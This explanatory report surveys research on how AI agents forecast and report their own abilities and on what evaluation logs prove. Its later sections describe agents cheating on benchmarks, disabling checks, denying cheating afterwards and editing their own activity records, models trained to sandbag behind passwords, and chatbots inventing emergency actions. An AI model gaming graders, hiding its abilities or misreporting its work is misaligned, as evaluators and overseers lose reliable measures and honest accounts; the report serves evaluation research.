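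GPT-5's median overestimate also varied with reasoning effort, from 8.9 times at low effort to 3.8 times at high effort. Garikaparthi attributes this to the extra reasoning, which makes the work take longer and so brings the actual time closer to a forecast that was already too long.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran their agents at maximum effort and timed each task once per agent. The time for any one task is therefore uncertain, but random variation is unlikely to explain a threefold error across 222 tasks. Fable's average overestimate of 1.3 times is less certain. When the researchers moved Fable from Claude Code to Codex for another experiment, its runs took a median of 1.7 times as long. A slowdown of that size would have turned the overestimate into an underestimate.

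A short run can also mean that the agent stopped too soon, in which case the long forecast might have been right about a finished job. This probably explains only part of the gap. In the experiment that told agents how long to work, each task's longest request was typically 16 times its shortest, yet the score was the same at both lengths for nearly two thirds of tasks and higher at the longer one for only about a quarter. (Some of the unchanged scores will be tasks that the agent failed both times.)

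None of this concerns whether the agent can do the work at all. A model can predict that it will be slow and still overestimate its chance of success. Barkan and colleagues found this overconfidence in every model they tested on coding tasks.

### Estimates after a run

Looking back is easier, because an agent can search the record of a finished run for clock readings. To see which parts of that record mattered, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent about its runs of 23 tasks and removed sources of information in stages:

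1. The agent continued its finished session and had a tool that reported elapsed time.
2. It continued the session with only its ordinary tools.
3. It continued the session with no tools.
4. The model received a reconstructed transcript of the session, with no tools.
5. The model received the same transcript without timestamps or other signs of time.

With the elapsed-time tool, the answers were almost exact. Accuracy changed little between the second stage and the fourth, so the agents did not need their tools or the original session as long as they had the transcript. At the fifth stage, the typical error grew 2.5-fold for Astra, 1.9-fold for Fable and fivefold for Sol. That stage also left out the encrypted reasoning, so the missing clock readings may not account for the whole decline in accuracy.

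Counting the visible events in a transcript, a much cruder method, tracked runtime about as well as the agents' own estimates did. In a preliminary study, the event count in a Claude Code transcript had a correlation of 0.91 with runtime, compared with 0.86 for the agents' estimates. In Codex, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.48. The models in Garikaparthi's study had no timestamps, and GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for work that had taken 8. When it ran as an agent, it estimated 30 seconds for runs that took ten minutes.

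A transcript is less useful for judging how well the work went, because it does not contain the final grade. After rebuilding programs, agents in the preliminary studies rated themselves from 0 to 100 without seeing the hidden tests. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by an average of 20 points, and Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s for several runs that had scored below 50%. Opus 5, by contrast, usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points, and gave itself 86% for runs that had scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

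That understates the quality of the finished work, but it may not reflect modesty. Opus 5 averaged 96.8% on these tasks, which left little room for guessing too high. A model that always guesses about 85% will underestimate its score when it does well and overestimate it when it does badly. Similarly, if it always guesses an hour and a half for its working time, the guess may be accurate or far too long depending on how quickly it works.

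### False claims of inability

In *Line of Duty*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) looked for contradictions in which a model calls a task impossible and then does it. They had five models from 2024 write tasks that the models could do and tasks that they could not. In a separate step, each model received 400 of its own tasks of each type and either answered each one or declared it infeasible and gave a reason.

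The paper defines two rates:

overconfidence = tasks written as feasible but later declined / all tasks written as feasible

conservatism = tasks written as infeasible but later answered / all tasks written as infeasible

Kale and Nadadur report a score that combines overconfidence and conservatism, but the separate rates can be calculated from their other figures. Let A be the share of all tasks on which the model's two judgements agreed, including the reason for any refusal. Let F be the share of the tasks written as infeasible that the model later declined for the original reason, and let I be the share of all its refusals that fall into that group. Since there were equal numbers of feasible and infeasible tasks, overconfidence is 1 − 2A + F, and conservatism is overconfidence plus 1 − F/I. With the plainer of the two prompts, this gives the following rates, accurate to about two percentage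 points because of rounding.

| Model | Overconfidence | Conservatism |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6% | 11% |
| Mistral Large | 15% | 6% |

Neither column measures understatement directly, because nobody graded the answers. One task that Claude wrote as infeasible asked for a fix to the error in a function but supplied only the word "ERROR". A model that replies to this hasn't shown an ability it had denied. Claude also declined 30% of the tasks it had written as feasible. It may have been wrong to think it could do them, as the label "overconfidence" implies, or it may have been wrong to decline them, in which case the left-hand column would contain understatements.

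The direction of the errors also depended on the type of task. All five models leaned towards overconfidence on tasks where the possible obstacle was expertise or computing power. Most leaned towards conservatism on tasks with missing context or vague instructions, where it is easy to produce some answer but hard to tell whether it succeeds. The study is therefore weak evidence that models deny skills they have.

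*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) looked for such denials more directly by asking models for a question they might fail to answer, along with the correct answer and the reason they might fail. Nearly all of them, including larger models, gave factual questions to which they clearly knew the answers. Taken literally, these responses understated the models' knowledge. But the request was awkward, because a model that can supply the correct answer can usually answer the question. A model could get round this, for example by shuffling a list and asking for the original order, but none did. They may have failed to solve this puzzle rather than underestimated what they knew.

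The best evidence of false inability comes from questions with known answers. *RefusalBench* (2025) tested whether models could answer from supplied documents and refuse when the information was inadequate. GPT-4o wrongly refused more than 60% of the answerable questions in one of the two test sets. It failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have. Its refusals therefore understated what the documents allowed it to answer, although they do not show whether its answers would have been right.

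### Invented abilities

Models also claim abilities that they lack. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, created 1,036 impossible tasks by removing tools from possible ones. To choose which tools to remove, they had three strong models complete each original task and picked the tools that all the successful runs had used. They told each agent to check whether the task was possible with the tools it had, and to stop if it wasn't.

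The nine models tested on their own carried on anyway in 23.5% (GPT-5.5) to 73.9% (Qwen3.5-9B) of cases. In 91 of the 100 such cases that the researchers checked by hand, the agent gave a final answer without calling any of the required tools. The instructions forbade using the model's own knowledge in place of a missing tool, so some of these agents may have ignored that rule rather than misjudged their tools.

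Having one model plan and another carry out the plan sharply reduced the error rate, to 2.6% for the best pair. Cheng and colleagues suggest that planning first reveals which tools are missing. But they gave the pairs only impossible tasks, so a planner that called every task impossible would have scored perfectly. The pairs might therefore also call some feasible tasks impossible, which this test could not detect.

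Lee (2026), in *Protective Capacity Hallucination*, studied a more alarming kind of invention, in which a chatbot says it is calling the police or sending paramedics when it cannot. Eight models played assistants in places such as a water park, a bar and an aeroplane, without being told what they could and could not do. Each model went through each of 17 scenarios 100 times, making 13,600 sessions in total. In some scenarios one person described an incident, and in others the people involved argued in front of the assistant.

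When someone reported unwanted sexual contact at the water park, five of the eight models never claimed such an action. When the two people argued about the same incident, seven of the eight claimed one in at least 98% of sessions, while GPT-5.6 never did. The rates were far lower for violence between partners, at most 40% and mostly below 10%, even though some of the injuries were worse. Lee attributes the difference to developers having trained the models to respond to domestic violence but not having stated the limits of a water-park assistant.

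The coding rule was broad enough to count an offer to help contact the venue's management, which a real water park's assistant might well be able to do. Lee also didn't test a version that spelled out the assistant's limits, so the study doesn't show that this would stop the false claims. It does show that the same model can describe its abilities honestly in one setting and invent abilities in another, so any general label of "modest" or "boastful" is unsafe.

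### Testing the possible causes

Researchers have suggested several reasons why models understate what they can do, some better supported than others. A system could also understate its abilities deliberately if it gained by appearing weak, but comparing its reports with its results can only measure the error and can't show why it occurred.

#### Training text about older systems

Much of what a model has read about AI describes weaker systems, so it might well repeat their limits as its own. An outdated picture of AI would explain the low exam predictions that Blandfort and Pawar collected, both for AI in general and for the models themselves. But it would not explain why the predictions became too high once the models saw the questions.

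The timing studies are also inconclusive. OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B presumably learned from similar text about AI as the larger models did, yet their estimates of their own speed were too high. A proper test would compare otherwise similar models trained on older and newer text. None of these studies did that, so this cause is plausible but untested.

#### Estimates borrowed from human work

Training text contains many accounts of how long jobs take people and few of how long they take a particular model. Garikaparthi argues that models use the human figures instead, which would explain why GPT-5 gave human-scale estimates for work that took it seconds. The argument fits the results, but Garikaparthi did not test it by asking models how long the tasks would take people.

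In 4,100 fresh sessions, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked models how long tasks would take, varying only whether the question was about the model itself, a frontier AI agent or a skilled human professional. Fable 5's estimates were about four times longer for the human than for itself, and Sol's were about three times longer. Small changes in wording, such as "finish" for "complete", shifted the answers by only about 10%. Fable 5 estimated that rebuilding one piece of software, LuaJIT, would take it 480 minutes and a human 240,000.

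The models therefore did not simply repeat a human estimate, but they may have started from one and reduced it by too little. Neither model predicted that it would be faster than a person on short tasks, while the predicted advantage grew to about tenfold on long ones. Self-forecasts were also less accurate on short tasks, as one would expect if the models adjusted too little there. Fable 5's explanations don't help much, since it listed technical steps for its own times and sometimes named the programmer who first did the job for the human times.

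The borrowed-estimate explanation therefore has partial support, and only for running time. People usually underestimate how long their own tasks will take, but even an optimistic human forecast can be far too long for a machine that does the job in seconds.

#### Trained disclaimers

Developers train models to say that they cannot do certain things. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) collected more than 8,600 refusals from public datasets used to turn a raw language model into an assistant, and sorted them by reason. Besides legal and safety grounds, their scheme has a group for things a model cannot do, either because it lacks a "modality", such as producing images, or because it lacks a skill, such as working out a difficult calculation.

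*Recognizing Limits* (2024) describes how developers can deliberately train a model to say that it can't do something. They find the training questions the original model can't answer and replace the answers with refusals in varied wording. Such a refusal can be correct at the time but become false when the model gains a tool or learns more. Users who believe it may then never try the task.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports experimental evidence that refusal training can hold back correct answers. The models were trained to refuse both unsafe requests and questions they could not answer. When the safety training came first, their general capability and number of correct answers fell substantially, but this did not happen when the order was reversed. Teaching a model to refuse therefore does not inevitably make it overcautious. However,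 the experiment measured performance, and the models were not asked to describe their abilities.

Cheng and colleagues' results also suggest that training affects how readily a model reports its limits. Larger Qwen3.5 models were better than smaller ones at stopping when a tool was missing, but larger Llama 3.1 models were worse. The largest Llama model tended to keep offering partial answers and alternatives, which the researchers connect with training that rewards staying engaged over refusing. Size alone cannot explain these opposite trends, but the comparison did not isolate the effect of any one part of the training.

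Trained disclaimers are the best-supported of the proposed causes of false "I can't" statements. The training data contain such statements, developers have a method for adding more, and refusal training can suppress correct answers. But no experiment has tested whether a model trained to disclaim a particular ability keeps denying it after gaining that ability.

#### Ignorance of the tools supplied

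A model that doesn't know it has a browser will probably say that it cannot look things up. Cheng and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing this, but it removed tools that the agents needed, so it mainly measured how often they claimed too much. A researcher could test for understatement by supplying a useful tool and varying how clearly the instructions described it.

The researchers' quality check does show how an agent could understate its ability. Two people reviewed 283 of the supposedly impossible tasks and judged that 15 were not clearly impossible. Eight of those could have been completed with another tool, for example where the researchers had removed a dictionary but left an encyclopedia and a search engine. An agent that called one of these eight tasks impossible would have been wrong, but the benchmark would have marked it correct.

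In another preliminary study, more information did not make Opus 5's or Sol's forecasts of their own running time consistently more accurate. The models forecast how long they would take to rebuild a program, first from the task description alone, then with the program's documentation, and then with a working environment and tools to explore it. Sol's forecasts, which were already too long, grew longer.

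## What a recorded success or failure proves

When a log shows an agent solving a hard problem, the agent may have the ability to solve it, or it may have guessed, copied a published answer or had help from a person. The log is good evidence of the ability only if the ability explains the success much better than the other explanations do.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the comparison exact:

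odds of ability over rival, after = odds before × P(record if ability) / P(record if rival)

Suppose a system would answer a four-option question correctly 90% of the time if it had the relevant knowledge and 25% of the time if it guessed. A correct answer then multiplies the odds that it knew rather than guessed by 3.6. If the answer is instead a random 20-character password, getting it right almost rules out guessing. But a correct password is no evidence against copying, because a system that had found the password in a file would also get it right.

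In 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found in its logs of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, that models had solved some exercises by looking up answers. In each exercise, an agent has to attack a system or examine files to find a secret string called a flag. GPT-5 succeeded three times by finding flags or worked solutions online, and OpenAI's earlier model o3 did so once. Every model also tried to guess the flag in at least one exercise, but no guess was right.

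### Explanations other than ability

| Explanation | What in the record would count against it |
|---|---|
| Luck | Repeated successes, or an answer too specific to guess |
| Looked-up answer | A full list of searches, downloads and opened files, with no solution among them |
| Human steering | Every message that people sent, with no hints in them |
| Work done by the scaffold | Runs in which a weaker model fails in the same scaffold |
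| Grading error | The finished work, which also passes a second, independent check |
| Altered record | A matching copy that the agent had no way to change |

Looking things up is part of ordinary work, so a search in a log isn't suspicious in itself. CAISI gave agents internet access during SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, to install the packages they needed. In two of 498 tasks, o3 used it to read a newer version of the code in which the bug was already fixed. A programmer facing a new bug has no fixed version to read, so those two successes are weak evidence of o3's skill at fixing new bugs. Agents can also find answers offline, as when they found a Cybench flag in a configuration file that contained it by accident.

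Successful look-ups were rare in these logs, although CAISI's search may have missed some, and they may be more common elsewhere. CAISI's *Background* cites the company Scale AI, which blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks and saw performance fall by about 15%. The same page argues that a model's intentions don't matter here. An agent can follow all its instructions and still reach the answer in a way that doesn't require the ability being tested.

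The presence of a shortcut doesn't by itself discredit a success. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, look for three links: the agent could reach the shortcut, the agent used it, and the grader credited the result. If an agent opens a file of hidden answers but the file doesn't influence what it submits, the success still counts.

One of the 2,385 audited logs came from a task on sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put any list of a given length in order. The agent submitted a published design with 60 comparisons and got full marks, but the log contained no sign that it had searched for a design of its own. An agent can remember a published design from training, so when the answer is already public, a log with no suspicious searches or downloads doesn't rule out copying.

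Shao and colleagues subtracted the score without a shortcut from the score with it wherever they could compare the two. The difference ranged from 0.45 to 1.00, and at 1.00 the agent's whole score came from the shortcut. They could make this comparison only where they had found a shortcut, so the figures don't describe benchmarks in general.

A person can supply the missing ability too, sometimes in the first prompt. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of testing whether a model can translate single French words. A fair prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator but can't include a French–English dictionary. Later messages can help in less obvious ways, as when a user writes "check that again" only after wrong answers and so tells the model which answers are wrong.

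Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, limit this kind of help in Thinkingbox, their test of agents on business tasks such as refunds and insurance claims. A simulated customer always opens with the same request, keeps the same goal, and gives further facts only when the agent asks.

The scaffold may also account for part of a recorded success. Suppose a model fixes a certain bug in 5% of attempts, and its scaffold makes 50 attempts and submits one that passes the tests. The whole system will fix the bug about 92% of the time, even though the model alone cannot fix it reliably. If a much weaker model does equally well in the same scaffold, either the scaffold accounts for most of the success or the task is easy.

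Grading errors arise because an automatic grader checks for a sign of success, which an agent may produce without doing the task. In CVE-Bench, agents have to exploit a known security flaw, and the grader checks for an effect such as the target server going down. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to crash the server with a specially written request. It instead overwhelmed the server with an endless stream of random data, and the grader counted this as a success. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, but it disabled the check instead. CAISI found five tasks that o4-mini had passed in ways like this.

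A run that ends in a shortcut is weak evidence of whether a model can do the task honestly, and how evaluators score such runs can change the headline result. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) estimated the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, which is METR's usual method, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. Counting them as failures is safer, but it can understate ability, because an agent that took a shortcut might also have managed the task honestly.

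Asking an agent whether it cheated doesn't settle whether it did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI believes that none of these attempts inflated its published results.

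An agent may be able to change the evidence. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that an agent in one British test edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) collects logs through channels that agents cannot manipulate and takes snapshots of the environment before and after each run. Shao and colleagues also keep a digital fingerprint of each submitted file, which would no longer match if anyone changed the file later.

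### The arithmetic of luck

Suppose each attempt has a chance q of succeeding by luck, and the attempts are independent. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If an AI has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding on each attempt at a task, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in 100 attempts, 63% in 1,000 and 95% in 3,000. The log of a successful attempt looks the same in every case, so a reader needs to know how many attempts were made to judge it. That number is hard to find out when people don't report their failures.

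The reader also needs to estimate q, which depends on the kind of answer. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) examined a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. A random guess among those values would be right one time in 30, and a set of 100 guesses would include the correct answer 97% of the time. A small Qwen model given 8,192 attempts at each problem answered every one correctly at least once. By contrast, random guessing would not produce a long program that passes a thorough set of tests.

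### Success at least once and success every time

Two measures with confusingly similar names describe repeated attempts. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. If a system has made n attempts at a task and succeeded c times, the usual estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

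where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The first formula gives the share of those choices that include at least one success, and the second gives the share that include only successes.

Take a record of four successes in five attempts:

| k | pass@k from the record | pass^k from the record | pass^k if the true success rate is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
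| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

At k = 5, the same record scores a perfect 1 on one measure and 0 on the other. The 0 means only that one of the five attempts failed, and a system with a true success rate of 80% would succeed five times in a row about a third of the time. Both formulas give the right answer on average over many such records, but a single short record can be far off, so neither number is a reliable forecast.

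*AgentWorld* (2026) makes this mistake with a record of eight successes in ten. The formula gives a pass^8 of 2.2%, which the paper describes as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. If the true success rate is 80%, that chance is 17%.

Li and colleagues gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks in Thinkingbox. Qwen3.8-27B had an average success rate of 52%. It succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks but on every attempt for only 11%, so the share of tasks it "can do" depends on whether "can" means succeeding at least once or every time. Claude Opus 5 was more consistent, with an average success rate of 66.5% and success on every attempt for 47.5% of the tasks.

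Many published scores would not show this difference. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) argues that researchers often report only the average success rate, too often from a single run, and rarely state how many runs they used.

### Whether one genuine success is enough

Suppose a record rules out copying, outside help and grading errors, and shows that the system succeeded once in a thousand attempts. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person who succeeded that rarely was able to do the task.

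In *Chance, Ability, and Control*, Mandelkern (2024) argues that trying to do something and succeeding is enough to show that you were able to do it. His example is Susie, a small child who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. It sounds contradictory to say that Susie might try to hit the bullseye and succeed, but she can't hit it. And if someone asks how likely she is to be able to hit it on her three o'clock throw, the natural answer is 0.1%. If ability required control, the answer should be zero, because everyone knows that Susie has no control over where the dart lands.

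The opposing view is that a fluke isn't an ability. In *Does Success Entail Ability?*, Boylan imagines a bad darts player who never misses the board, and divides the board into a million tiny regions. The next dart will certainly land in one of them. If success were enough for ability, the player would be able to hit some particular region on this throw, which is hard to believe. Boylan still accepts that a player who has hit the bullseye was able to hit it, but saying "I can hit it" before the throw seems to imply control.

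Some cases may have no clear answer. Schwarz's *Santorio on being neither able nor unable* discusses a mediocre player about whom both "she is able to hit the bullseye" and "she is not able to" sound wrong.

Both sides are talking about a single action at a particular time, so they disagree less than it may seem. Mandelkern thinks everyone will agree that doing something once doesn't show that you can do it in general. One genuine success therefore supports "the system was able to prove this theorem" far better than "the system can prove theorems like this".

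Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers, often raises the success rate per attempt. AI researchers have a similar dispute over whether it creates new abilities or makes the model use existing ones more often.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) makes the best case for counting rare successes. It reports that models could already produce correct answers before reinforcement learning if they had 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is feasible in practice. Programming answers had to pass tests, and the researchers also checked mathematics answers by hand. Anyone who ignored these rare successes would wrongly credit the training with creating the ability. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) still relies on the same test, by which training has extended a model's ability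 if the trained model solves problems that the original could not solve in an equally large number of attempts.

Dragoi and colleagues argue for measuring reliability, because pass@k approaches 1 as k grows for any problem that a model could get right by luck. They propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. One model might solve every problem half the time, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have an average score of 50%, but at τ = 0.8 the first model's Cover@τ is 0 and the second's is 50%.

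On five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, the original Qwen model solved 15% at τ = 0.2 and 1% at τ = 0.8. The best of the trained versions solved 34% and 23%, respectively. The original model was therefore very unreliable at much of what it could do in the weak sense, although these figures alone can't distinguish lucky guesses from sound but rare solutions.

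*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) tries to separate lucky guesses from correct reasoning by counting a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. This doesn't require the model to succeed reliably. The method is most convincing for tasks such as proofs, where the reasoning is what the model was asked to produce, because in other tasks the written reasoning may not be what led to the answer. One valid proof shows that the system was able to prove the theorem, however many attempts it took, but a claim that it would do so again also requires a count of the failures.

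### What repeated failure proves

A failure can also have explanations other than a lack of skill. The agent may have been unlucky, refused, run out of time or lacked a tool, or the test may have been flawed. AISI accidentally made one hacking task impossible, so failing it is no evidence about skill. CAISI once told agents not to look up "any additional information" about a security flaw, although it thought they could reasonably download the affected program's source code, as a human researcher often would. An agent that obeyed the instruction might have failed because it didn't have the code.

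If the test is sound, repeated failures do limit how high the success rate can be. With a true rate of q, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on q:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were above the bound, a run of n failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

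| Attempts, all failed | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Five failures in a row are compatible with a system that succeeds almost half the time. Standard formulas can hide this. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a record with no successes gives an estimated pass@k of zero for every k. The estimated error can also be zero, which makes the estimate look certain.

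The bound assumes the attempts are independent. If a model's settings remove all randomness, a thousand runs of the same prompt may amount to a single attempt. The bound also applies only to the model, prompt, tools and budget the researchers used. A small change to any of them could raise the success rate from nearly zero to nearly one.

### Abilities that ordinary tests miss

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. Someone without the password could run thousands of tests, see only weak answers and calculate a very low upper bound on the success rate, even though the model had the ability. Because the researchers had hidden the ability themselves, they could check whether an elicitation method had found it, whereas nobody knows in advance whether an ordinary model has a hidden ability.

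They then tried to unlock the models without the password. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, was the most effective method. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, one good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice exam questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Examples from one subject usually unlocked other subjects too, even when each had its own password.

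One worked example cannot teach a model to program, so a result like this in an ordinary model would also suggest that it already had the ability. When more examples are needed, a useful comparison is to give the same ones to a similar model that lacks the ability.

Without good examples, the hidden abilities were harder to recover. Training on flawed examples left the model's performance below its true level, however many examples the researchers used. They also tried rewarding correct answers, in one version by having the model write 640 solutions per round and training it on the best 64, for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the ability on programming tasks but worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model, imitating a weak one, performed so poorly that it rarely found a correct solution.

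A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average has only a 6% chance of succeeding at all in a round of 640 attempts, so the round will usually contain no success to reward.

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that abilities hidden for other reasons may be harder to unlock than the ones they studied, which depended on a simple rule about a password. In a toy task, unlocking models that had learned the rule from the start of training took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models that learned it later.

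The models in that study are small and old by now, but researchers have kept using the method. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) added "circuit-broken" models, whose training disrupts their internal processing when the password is missing. Better prompts could recover the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only fine-tuning could recover it in the circuit-broken models.

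*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on both kinds of model. Each kind included a basic version of Mistral and an "instruct" version trained to follow instructions. The figures are percentages of correct answers without the password.

| Method | Password-locked, basic | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, basic | Circuit-broken, instruct |
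|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Adding random noise to the model | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Retraining selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

No method was best on every model. On the basic circuit-broken model, an evaluator who tried only worked examples would have recorded 27%, while writing the start of the model's answer for it raised the score to 61%. On the password-locked models, worked examples did much better than fine-tuning. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked their own model, they included a worked example in the exam prompts so that the model would learn to answer badly despite it. How well a method works therefore depends on how the ability was hidden.

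The last row shows Niyigaba and colleagues' own method. They retrained the attention heads whose links to other heads changed most when the model was underperforming. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that pass information between words.

Another test used models that had simply been told to answer badly. Five worked examples raised Qwen3-32B's score on exam questions from 27% to 73% but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%. Fine-tuning raised Mistral-24B's score to 68%, so the failure of the worked examples did not mean that the model lacked the knowledge.

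When an evaluator fails to elicit an ability, how strongly this suggests that the model lacks it depends on the methods the evaluator tried. The evidence is strongest when the evaluator has tried several different methods, including fine-tuning on good examples, and has already used each one to recover a known hidden ability from a similar model.

### From a log to controlled repetition

A log of one surprising success is a good reason to run an experiment. The researcher first writes down the claim to test, including the type of task, the conditions and the success rate that would show the system can do it. They then run the system on new tasks under fixed conditions and keep a record of every attempt.

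Fresh tasks guard against copied and remembered answers. They should require the same skill as the original but have no published solution, and the researcher should choose them before seeing how the system does. Repeating the original task helps measure luck, but it can't rule out copying, because an agent that found the answer online once can find it again. Twenty attempts at one task give the success rate on that task, while one attempt at each of twenty tasks shows how far the skill extends.

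Fixed conditions include the model version, scaffold, instructions, tools, time limit and amount of human help. Each attempt should also start from the same state. Thinkingbox resets its databases and opens a separate session for every run, because attempts are not independent if the agent can see changes left by an earlier one.

Researchers can remove a suspected shortcut and see whether the agent still succeeds. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends adding tests that the agent doesn't know about, stating clear rules in the instructions, and marking runs that break them as failures. CAISI now runs its coding tests entirely offline. For hacking tests, it allows agents to install software and visit approved websites, because people legitimately use the internet for this work and a complete ban could make agents look less capable than they are.

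A researcher needs to fix the number of attempts in advance, or they could stop at the first success. Suppose the original log showed one success after an unknown number of failures. If 20 new attempts all fail, the success rate under the new conditions is probably below 14%, and the original success may have been luck or may have depended on something the researcher changed. If 12 of the 20 succeed, luck is no longer a plausible explanation if the task is hard to guess, but the true rate could still be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

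A complete record includes the attempts that crashed, timed out or ended in a refusal. Researchers may have good reason to leave some of these out of the success rate, for example when a server failed before the agent started. They should set the rule for exclusions before the runs begin and keep the excluded logs in the record so that other people can check the exclusions.

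## Finding abilities by reading transcripts

A researcher who already has thousands of logs can often learn from them, before running new tests, whether agents failed for lack of skill or for some other reason. Researchers call this log analysis or transcript analysis. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 6,390 attempts at hacking exercises, many with a transcript as long as a novel. Researchers can rarely read every transcript, so they use language models to do most of the reading. Two tools for this are Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, and Inspect Scout, which AISI built with Meridian Labs. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* explains that Scout runs "scanners", each of which searches transcripts for one kind of event, such as a refusal or a call to a tool that doesn't exist.

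### The procedure

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes four principles for reading transcripts. Dubois and colleagues describe seven steps that largely overlap with these principles, and illustrate them with the hacking exercises in which agents had scored unexpectedly low.

The researcher starts by choosing a question, because the question determines which mistakes matter. Someone looking for a rare event, such as an agent deleting a database, can check every flagged transcript by hand, so missed cases matter much more than false alarms. Someone measuring how much refusals lower a score has to worry about both.

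Next, the researcher checks that the logs contain the information needed to answer the question. To decide whether an agent broke a rule, they need all the rules it received, which may come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the company that provides the model. To find out whether a behaviour is associated with success, they need the scores. Kirgis and colleagues also want the log to include what the grader received and how it decided, because graders make mistakes.

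People should then read some of the transcripts themselves. Dubois and colleagues suggest including passes, failures, runs that hit a limit, and runs by agents that solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. Reading can turn up problems that nobody thought to search for. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will help with harmful requests, researchers noticed only later that error messages displayed a folder name containing "benchmark", which revealed that the model was being tested.

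In the hacking exercises, reading turned up refusals, so Dubois and colleagues searched all the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed those in other words. They therefore wrote a rubric, a set of rules for labelling transcripts, with four categories:

- The agent makes an honest attempt.
- It refuses at some point but makes real progress.
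- It avoids the task without openly refusing.
- It keeps refusing and never tries.

A language model then applied the rubric to whole transcripts. At first it sometimes continued the hacking exercise instead of grading it, so the researchers clarified its task in the prompt. They recommend asking such a judge to explain its label first and cite the relevant lines, because judges sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. Judges can also miss details in the middle of a long text, and some favour longer answers or answers from models like themselves.

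To find out how accurate the judge is, people label some of the same transcripts, ideally without seeing its labels. The sample has to include transcripts that the judge didn't flag, or its misses will go unnoticed. Three measures are common:

precision = correct flags / all flags

recall = correct flags / all cases the judge should have flagged

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

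Dubois and colleagues checked their judge on 400 transcripts. It had an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting whether the agent refused, and it chose the correct category out of four 99.0% of the time. These scores are excellent, but they are for Claude Sonnet 4. The guide names GPT-5 as the judge, even though it advises checking everything again when the model changes.

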